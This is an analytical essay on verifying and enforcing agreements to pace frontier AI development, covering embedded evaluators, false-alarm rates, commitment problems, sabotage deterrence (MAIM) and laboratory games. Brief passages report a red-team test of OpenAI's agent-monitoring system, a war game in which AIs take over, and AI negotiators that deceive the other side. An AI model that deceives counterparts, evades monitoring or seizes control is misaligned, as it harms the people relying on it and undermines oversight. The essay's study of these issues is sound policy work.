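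Internal use of models is harder to check. A developer might respect a limit on training but use its chips to run thousands of copies of a finished model to do AI research. Harack and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell one kind of work from another, even with a lot of data on how chips are being used. Their methods could cover running models as well as training them, but the monitors would then also handle customers' private data and military work, which gives everyone more reason to object to the monitoring.

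### Spies and insiders

Finding undeclared projects is mainly a job for intelligence agencies. Until 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites and spies, without inspections, to check that the other was complying with their nuclear arms agreements. States can use these methods immediately and without the other side's permission. A satellite shows roughly how big a data centre is, and a spy or a hacker may find out what it is for.

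But this access can disappear whenever the target improves its security. A state that finds a violation may also keep quiet, since publishing the evidence could expose the source. Harack and colleagues conclude that intelligence can help catch false declarations but can't replace cooperative checks.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a project is for, and protecting them is quicker and cheaper than installing new hardware. An agreement could give inspectors the right to interview staff, and give staff a safe way to report violations. But a government determined to cheat can keep witnesses away from inspectors or hire only people it trusts. A lack of reports would therefore be stronger evidence of compliance at a company whose engineers often move to its competitors than at a secret military laboratory.

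### How much to reveal

States have resisted inspection for fear of exposing secrets. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers could use what the inspectors learned about his security services to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have to see the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies.

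For AI, the trade-off between openness and secrecy is mild for some kinds of inspection and severe for others. Harack and colleagues think that letting an inspector walk round a data centre and see its layout, machines and cables would give away very little. But an inspector who reads the training code may learn how to build the model. Armed forces may not even want a rival to know where their chips are. One idea is to put the chips and monitoring equipment in sealed containers, which inspectors would check before the military moved them somewhere secret.

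Delaying disclosure can protect some secrets, because old information is less useful to a competitor. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long enough lag can make pacing impossible to sustain. Another approach is to let a trusted outsider see nearly everything and publish only conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable, and compared the arrangement to bank supervisors sometimes working inside the banks they oversee.

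In the United States, government examiners work inside the largest banks. They have a legal right to see the books, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. Even so, they don't always prevent failures. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

METR has none of those powers. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants, and METR's people are too close to the company. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

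Outside evaluators have gained more access during 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models in a pilot, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For a later review of an Anthropic risk report, the evaluators worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

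On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's team had begun work under the new terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentioned early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require them to remove some sensitive information. In November Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed that the law require embedded evaluators.

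### What METR could and could not establish

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best test so far of what outside assessors can learn with access inside a developer. METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August to late October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on training compute, staffing, the use of AI and the performance of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

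METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure had been 1.3 or 3 times. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

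Asking a developer's staff doesn't settle how much AI speeds up the developer's work. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May 2026, it had already criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

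Compliance with a treaty that capped progress at twice the old rate would therefore be as hard to judge as Anthropic's own threshold, even from inside the company. An enforceable limit on AI-driven research would need a better measure of progress, or would have to restrict something easier to count, such as the compute that AI agents use for research.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Anthropic's worry that the evidence would help other developers is plausible, but those same developers would need to see it before trusting Anthropic to pace its development. For now they have to take METR's word. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged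 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

A body with legal powers could see the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and wants Congress to subpoena the full report. A subpoena might reassure American regulators and competitors, but it would reassure China less, because China has little reason to rely on Congress or on an American non-profit that an American company invited in.

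Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety research, before METR had reached a conclusion. A rival would want that information to tell whether a developer was really pacing. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

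An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also a target for theft. In August 2026 METR reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and others later probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but considers both incidents near misses.

Embedded evaluators look more useful for checking a safety standard, because they can attack a safeguard to see whether it holds. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that an outsider could hardly have found by reading OpenAI's safety policy.

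### How often an alarm is false

Even an accurate monitoring system produces mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 data centres, and ten of them are secretly running forbidden training. A system that flags 90 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of the honest centres would flag nine cheats and about 50 honest centres.

| | Cheating | Honest | Share of alarms that are false |
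|---|---|---|---|
| **All data centres** | 10 | 990 | |
| **Flagged by one check** | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |
| **Flagged by two independent checks** | 8.1 | 2.5 | 23% |

In general, if a share *q* of the centres cheat, and the system flags a share *d* of the cheats and a share *m* of the honest centres, the share of alarms that are false is

(1 − *q*)*m* / ((1 − *q*)*m* + *qd*).

If cheating occurred at only one of the thousand centres, 98 per cent of the alarms would be false. Under a treaty that counted every alarm as a violation, most accusations would be against parties that had complied.

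Requiring a second check with the same error rates to confirm the first removes most of the false alarms, but misses about two cheats in ten instead of one. This works only if the two checks' errors are independent. Two analysts who study the same satellite picture may both mistake a new cooling system for an expansion, but an inspector at the site would not.

Some arms control treaties allow challenge inspections, in which one party asks to see a particular site. With these numbers, following up every alarm from the first check would mean about 58 visits, nearly 50 of them to honest centres that might have secrets to protect. A state could also demand visits as a cover for spying, so Harack and colleagues advise negotiators to carefully define the right to inspect. Limiting the number of visits would discourage such abuse but leave some alarms unexplained, and a cheat could then dismiss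 a genuine alarm as another false one.

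## Making defection costly when power is shifting

Suppose Birch has proof that Alder is cheating. Birch may be able to sue if both are American companies. But if they are states, no higher authority will punish Alder, so Birch has to do it. The simplest punishment is to start racing too.

### When the threat of a renewed race is enough

In this example, Alder and Birch play their original prisoner's dilemma every month. Each paces until the other races, and then races forever. The monthly payoff is *R* (60) for mutual pacing, *T* (70) for racing alone and *P* (50) when both race. The discount factor *δ* is the value of a payoff next month as a fraction of the same payoff now.

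Pacing for ever is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). A cheat gets *T* once and *P* in every later month, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Pacing is at least as good if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Here the right side is 10/20, so each developer must value next month's payoffs at least half as much as this month's. The first set of payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* (4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual racing) also gives a threshold of one half. If the dangers of racing lower the value of mutual racing to 1, the threshold falls to one third, because each side has more to fear from a return to racing.

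Slow detection weakens the threat. If Birch takes *k* months to notice cheating, the threat deters Alder only if *δᵏ* is at least a half. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, Alder gains nothing by cheating if Birch notices within six months, but it does gain if Birch takes seven.

The formula also assumes there will always be a next month in which to punish the cheat. Suppose instead that a month of racing alone might give the cheat a permanent lead worth 90 a month. If no lead results, both sides race from then on and get 50 a month each.

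| Chance that one defection brings a permanent lead | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 0.50 |
| **10%** | 0.63 |
| **20%** | 0.83 |
| **25% or more** | None is high enough |

At 25 per cent, a developer that cheats can expect an average of 60 a month after its first month, the same as it would get by pacing. Patience no longer discourages cheating, because a more patient developer also cares more about a permanent lead.

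### When the stronger side cannot make a believable promise

An agreement can also fail before anyone cheats if both sides know that one of them is about to become much stronger. Fearon listed this among the reasons wars happen, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) worked out when it leads to fighting.

Suppose Alder expects to finish a powerful AI system next year and Birch does not. They have 20 units of value to divide this year and 100 next year. Birch could force a confrontation now, such as a blockade or a war, which would destroy a fifth of the value in both years and give the rest to the winner. Each side would have an even chance of winning now, but Alder would have a 95 per cent chance next year.

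| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| **Confrontation now** | 48 | 48 |
| **Equal shares in both years** | 60 | 60 |
| **The most Alder can credibly offer** | 76 | 44 |

Alder would promise equal shares, but Birch couldn't rely on that promise, because next year Alder could expect 76 from forcing a confrontation itself. That leaves Birch with at most 24. Even if Alder gives up all 20 this year, Birch ends up with 44 and would rather act now.

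Better inspections wouldn't solve the problem, because neither side is hiding anything. Powell makes this point about Britain in 1939. As Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims, it became more willing to fight, because it was not prepared to satisfy them.

In Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down if the rising side's power grows by more than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight. Here the amount Alder can secure by force rises from 48 to 76, a gain of 28, while peace saves only 24. For very patient states sharing a constant flow of benefits, a fight that destroys a fraction *d* becomes worthwhile when one side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than

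*d*/(1 − *d*).

If fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, the limit is a jump of 25 percentage points.

The same thing can happen when striking first gives an advantage, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. It can also happen when a concession is a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. Advanced chips are such a concession, since a developer that receives them can demand more next time.

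### How large the shift might be

Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power far enough to justify a preventive attack. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. To disarm its rival, it would have to carry out thousands of steps correctly in an operation it could never test. A near-perfect missile defence would not be enough, because the rival could deliver its weapons in other ways. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

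In the example, Birch will wait if it is sure of getting at least 28 next year. Nuclear weapons might guarantee that, but Birch will act on what it believes. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible.

A company's breakthrough could cause this fear as easily as a government's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an extension of American state power. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

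Uncertainty can help, though. If Birch thinks there is only an even chance that Alder will pull ahead, and that otherwise they will stay equal, the most Birch can hope for by waiting rises from 44 to 62. Patell and Guest conclude that the United States might only need to make it seem less likely that it would use powerful AI to destroy a rival state, without proving beyond doubt that it never would.

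### What the rising side can offer

Alder cannot pay Birch enough in advance from this year's resources to make waiting worthwhile, because that would take 24 and only 20 is available. Alder could try to borrow the rest against next year's gains, but Birch could take the larger payment and attack anyway.

A neutral party could hold the payment in escrow instead, and give it to Birch if Alder broke its word. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising ways to make restraint believable, since the penalty doesn't depend on voters or other countries caring about a broken promise. But the deposit has to be worth more than Alder could gain by betraying Birch. If powerful AI brings enormous growth, a deposit that looks huge today may later be too small to deter Alder.

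Simply spending money to show good intentions doesn't work. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would be willing to spend as much. Even a government that sincerely promises restraint may lose office, or change its mind once it has overwhelming power.

Developing AI in stages reduces the size of each shift in power. If Alder's chance of winning rises from 50 to 95 per cent in three equal stages, each shift is 15 points, below the limit of 25 in Powell's formula. Birch can bargain again at each stage while it still has some power. Staging therefore makes promises more believable, and it also gives safety research time to catch up. It fails if one shift is much larger than expected, as it would be in a sudden intelligence explosion.

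Shared custody of compute would limit what Alder could do after pulling ahead. If the chips were in several countries, or could run a powerful system only with both sides' consent, Alder couldn't use the system alone. This would work only if Alder had no other chips that could run a copy.

Patell and Guest also consider building the limits into the AI, for example by training it to refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to the model weights can cheaply undo the training. The AI might also help build a successor without these limits, or invent something that people could use as a weapon without its help.

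If Alder will still need something from Birch next year, such as chips, materials or customers, Birch keeps some power to punish Alder for defecting. But a powerful AI might find substitutes for what Birch supplies. Patell and Guest worry that a state with a decisive advantage could reach a point where it no longer needs the international system or cares how other countries treat it.

The most direct remedy is to keep the parties level, so that neither expects to be overpowered. If both had an even chance of winning next year, Birch could expect to get at least 40 by waiting, and Alder could easily give it enough this year to make waiting worthwhile. But the leader would have to give up its advantage, and its rival would then have the same dangerous technology. Patell and Guest study a strategy in which the leader keeps its advantage but shows that it would not use that advantage to threaten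 a rival's survival. They argue that this would serve the leader's interest by making a destructive war less likely, and note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to promote stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

### Taking away chips, markets or benefits

A cheat that hasn't yet won may still need things that other countries control. Suppose the others respond to cheating by racing and imposing sanctions that reduce the cheat's payoff by 20 a month, unless it has already gained a permanent lead. In the earlier table, no discount factor was high enough to sustain the agreement once cheating had a 25 per cent chance of producing that lead. With the sanctions, that threshold rises to 50 per cent.

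The speed of a penalty matters as much as its size. A ban on new chips leaves a developer free to use those it already owns, so it could finish a training run before the ban had much effect. Cutting off rented compute takes effect at once. Stopping payments from a shared fund would too, but a developer close to winning may not care about losing its share.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Export controls already in force are a poor deterrent unless the state that imposed them is willing to lift them in return for restraint. Otherwise, a developer gains no access to chips by complying. Controls can also widen the leader's advantage, which may weaken the laggard's ability to race but, by Powell's reasoning, may also convince the laggard that it has to act soon.

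Sanctions work better if all the main suppliers and customers take part. In the essays by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones. Companies that met its standards could sell to governments at higher prices, and those that refused could lose valuable markets. Each member would still be tempted to sell to an excluded company, so the cartel would need to monitor its members too.

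Liability is more useful against companies than against states. It makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, but never more than the developer is worth. If a company worth $500 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 trillion, the expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company's expected payment is at most $5 billion. It would also pay only after the disaster. A contract could instead set a fixed penalty for breaking a safety rule, whether or not anyone was hurt.

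### The case for threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states would deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project with that aim before it succeeds.

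In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend deterrence as a way to manage a danger that will exist anyway. They argue that no major power would stand by while a rival built AI that might let it dominate everyone else. It couldn't trust the rival's assurances, and even the rival's allies would fear a loss of control. Frontier AI projects are also vulnerable because they need enormous data centres and fragile supply chains. States will therefore be tempted to interfere, and it would be safer if they agreed beforehand on what would provoke them and how far they would go.

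Hendrycks and Khoja recommend a ladder of responses, from limited disruption to more serious attacks, so that a state can show its determination and give its rival a chance to back down. They also want states to discuss their red lines and develop joint verification.

The proposal addresses the main weakness of the repeated game because it lets rivals respond before a cheat has won. If a developer that races alone has a 40 per cent chance of gaining a permanent lead, the threat of a renewed race can't deter it. Sabotage that stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed would reduce the chance to 20 per cent, and sufficiently patient developers would then keep pacing.

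It might also weaken the pressure to go first. Tan's formula for comparing the AI race with a nuclear standoff can be applied to the earlier numbers. Suppose a state loses 10 by attacking, and a first strike has an 80 per cent chance of disarming its rival. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 100, the state attacks only if victory is worth more than 37.5. If the loss would be 1,000, victory must be worth more than 262.5. In the AI race, the threshold stays at 12.5 however bad the disaster, because the rival is going to deploy its system anyway. A developer that could stop its rival from finishing would have less to lose by waiting.

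### Objections to MAIM

Critics doubt that states could say clearly what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks's main example of a trigger is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that waiting for this trigger leaves very little time to respond, and that automation may increase so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an unmistakable line.

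Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years. They add that red lines don't have to be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid with a cyberattack.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, but even METR's evaluators, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less.

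AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge in their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to respond to them.

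Poor visibility also makes mistaken attacks more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics, including Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), that a race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which would make it easier for a frightened government to act on a false alarm. If most alarms are false, most of the projects it attacked would be innocent.

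The threat of sabotage may not even be strong enough. MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, and notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. To deter a determined rival, a state might then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, with a much greater risk of war.

Rehman and colleagues raise a related problem: a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Even if sabotage had an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, the state could expect a net gain of 10 by trying and nothing by giving up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful if it steered states away from the riskiest methods and forced them to spend resources on protection, which is a more modest aim than preventing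 superintelligence.

### Whether to stay vulnerable

A state could respond to MAIM by protecting its data centres or spreading its work across many sites. Limited sabotage would then be less likely to work, and the state's rival would have to accept the project or attack more openly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protection would be slow and expensive, and would make a developer less competitive. They also think a state that protected its project while refusing to negotiate would reveal its aims, giving others time to respond. Under MAIM, states are therefore meant to avoid protecting their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.

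It is a lot to ask a government to leave its most valuable industry exposed to a rival, because some of the protection it would give up also keeps out thieves and terrorists. The government might also find it hard to explain that choice to voters.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient. It draws on the Cold War, when steps that stabilised the nuclear rivalry reduced each side's fear of a surprise attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. The disagreement is partly about what states should fear most. Resilience helps if the main danger is a panicked attack, but it also protects a project that really is reckless.

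### Threats with and without an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a path to cooperation. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations, and they think the threat of sabotage could provide the enforcement. But they say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty. In those forms, deterrence replaces an agreement, and each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

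The threat of sabotage is more useful when it backs an agreement. A treaty can define the forbidden activity, give an accused state a chance to answer before anyone acts, and reward restraint. In the earlier example, an 80 per cent chance of sabotage didn't deter a state from a project with an expected gain of 10. If giving up the project brought the state 30 in shared benefits, it would do better to comply. Without those benefits, sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to deter the project.

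Even with a treaty, the threat can't solve the whole commitment problem. It may stop Alder from finishing a system in secret, but it can't make Alder share the gains from one that it has finished and can defend. MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could detect violations more easily, and other states would have more time to respond with sanctions before anyone considered force. But states would have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

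## What experiments and war games show

Game theory describes what calculating players should do. Experimenters study what people actually do by paying volunteers to play small versions of the same games. War gamers put officials and experts into an imagined crisis and watch how they handle it.

### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

The closest experiments to joint pacing are about climate change, where restraint requires a sacrifice from everyone and everyone suffers if the group does too little. Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the first in 2008, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They divided 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the group's fund. Students kept their remaining money if the fund reached €120; otherwise, they lost it with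 a probability they knew in advance.

| Chance of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 | Expected payoff from paying nothing in a group that fails |
|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| **50%** | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| **10%** | 0 of 10 | €36 |

A student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. When the risk was 10 per cent, students could expect to keep more than that if their group failed, so the groups were right not to pursue success. When the risk was 90 per cent, success was worth far more than failure, but half of the groups still failed.

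Those students knew exactly how much was enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know. Forty groups of ten students played. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students each proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

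When the students knew that their group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, 8 of 10 groups avoided it. All 10 groups avoided it when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all 20 groups suffered the loss. Each student would have ended up with €30 if everyone had bought all their chips, and with €16 if no one had bought any.

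Groups also promised slightly more when the threshold was unknown, but bought less than half of what they pledged. With a known threshold and loss, they proposed about 152 chips on average, pledged 147 and bought 151. With an unknown threshold and a known loss, they proposed 166, pledged 158 and bought 77.

### Why an unknown threshold does so much damage

Suppose everyone else is buying enough chips to be safe, and one student considers buying one expensive chip fewer. That saves €0.95, because the chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, the missing chip adds only one percentage point to the chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €0.15. The student gains by cutting back, and so does everyone else. In a range of 10 chips, the missing chip adds ten points, or €1.50, so the student does better to buy it. In general, the safe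 outcome is an equilibrium only if

loss ≥ (price of a chip − its return to the buyer) × width of the range.

With these numbers, the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared ranges narrower and wider than this, using results from 500 students.

| Threshold | Expected loss from one missing chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
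|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment, so they probably come from the same groups. The middle rows are the new evidence, and they fit the theory well.

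Developers face the same difficulty. They may agree that AI will become uncontrollable at some level of capability, but nobody knows which level. A developer that slows down for one more month therefore removes only a little of the risk but bears the full commercial cost. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have an easier problem, because they know where the safety threshold is.

Still, the experiment doesn't prove that uncertainty would ruin an AI agreement. By the same formula, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would make the safe outcome an equilibrium even when the range is 100 chips wide. Compared with what developers give up by holding back, an AI disaster could be far worse than any loss a university would allow in an experiment. But the students all knew the range, whereas developers disagree about it, and some doubt that there is any danger.

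An agreement could also set its own threshold. If governments limit training compute and punish anyone who exceeds the limit, each developer knows where the penalty starts, even if nobody knows where the danger starts. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement for climate change, citing the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as an example.

### Warnings and conversation

Better science might narrow the range in time. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a test of this in which 240 people played a version of Milinski's game in groups of six. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

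| What the group knew | Average contributions | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Exactly $120** | $119 | 90% |
| **$0 to $240 throughout** | $101 | 42% |
| **Narrowed to $84–156** | $109 | 38% |
| **Narrowed to $108–132** | $124 | 61% |

Only the more precise warning clearly raised contributions afterwards. It had no statistically significant effect on the chance of disaster, but with ten groups per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A warning about AI would probably have to be just as precise. That is a lot to expect, because METR could only roughly estimate Anthropic's speed-up, and measuring present progress should be easier than locating a future danger.

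Talking helps more reliably when players know the threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which software made three poor players contribute the maximum for three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. When the players then chose for themselves without communicating, the rich still gave much less. When all six could make non-binding pledges, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor believed them, and many more groups reached the threshold. A leading developer may likewise need to show early that it will bear more of the burden.

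*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found, however, that communication helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind but had no effect on committed free riders. If one frontier developer is enough to cause a disaster, even one committed free rider could defeat the purpose of an agreement.

### A race in the laboratory

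In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people recruited online play an AI race in pairs, as rival companies. They analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied.

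A winner who had taken risks could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and risk-averse people to be more careful than others, but the results supported neither prediction.

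The rules may explain part of the first failure. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose safety would get 59 points each. A player who took a single risk against a safe rival would win the whole prize and face only a ninth of the maximum risk. That player would average about 103 points with a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 99 points with a maximum of 90 per cent, so the higher maximum hardly reduced the incentive to take the risk.

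The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was imitation. When the race was level and a player had just been safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. Players who began with a risk also tended to take more risks later. The imitation looks like the conditional behaviour that could sustain an agreement, since people who copy a rival's risk-taking may also copy its restraint.

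The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the one further ahead was less likely to take a risk, but this result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. When only the player's rival had just been safe, being further ahead was linked to slightly more risk-taking in the estimates. The researchers found all these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

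For AI, the experiment's biggest omission is the possibility of shared harm. One company's recklessness could make its rival lose the prize but could never cause a disaster for both. The players also could not make agreements, so the experiment shows how people race but does not test what might stop them.

### War games about the AI race

In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game, four teams typically act as governments and technology companies for four or five hours. Its developers published their lessons in 2024, after 43 games over four years. They wrote that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms" (quoted in Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). The firms stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful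 AI. Teams made international agreements in many games but had difficulty keeping them.

Powell's theory would predict those attacks, but the game can't show how likely they would be, because its designers decide what each move leads to. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan, a link that came from the game and not from the players.

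The developers' lessons also rest largely on what the people running the games noticed, and no comparison group played under different rules. Real leaders have more reason to be cautious than players, who don't have to answer to voters or generals or live with the deaths an attack would cause. Leaders also have months to bargain, rather than an afternoon. The games are better for finding moves that planners have overlooked than for estimating how often people would make them.

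RAND runs a different kind of exercise, in which participants play senior American officials advising the president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, in a scenario about two rival crash programmes, participants who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. The government would have had to bypass its usual procedures to act in time. This suggests that beliefs about a decisive advantage affect policy as well as theory, and could shorten the time available for talks. But all the participants play American officials, so the exercises show how one government might decide what it wants before it bargains with a rival.

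In two runs of a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, the result of bargaining depended on which country wanted the deal. When the United States was alarmed about AI and led the push for a pause, China accepted and humans kept control. When China was the alarmed one, it had little to offer an American government that was ahead and unworried. Even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to back China's proposal, and the AIs took over. Two games are very weak evidence, especially as the second began only about nine months before superintelligence, and one of the organisers thought China could have pushed harder. The pattern still fits Nash's rule, under which the side with the better fallback has more say over the terms.

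### Letting AI systems negotiate

Developers and states could also use AI systems to draft offers, search for trades or bargain on their behalf. Current models are probably good enough at ordinary negotiation to be useful. *PieArena* (2026) tested language models on realistic cases from a business-school negotiation course. GPT-5 did as well as or better than trained students, and OpenAI has since replaced it with much stronger models. The models also differed in how often they deceived the other side and how accurately they calculated, which the value of the final deal alone would not have shown.

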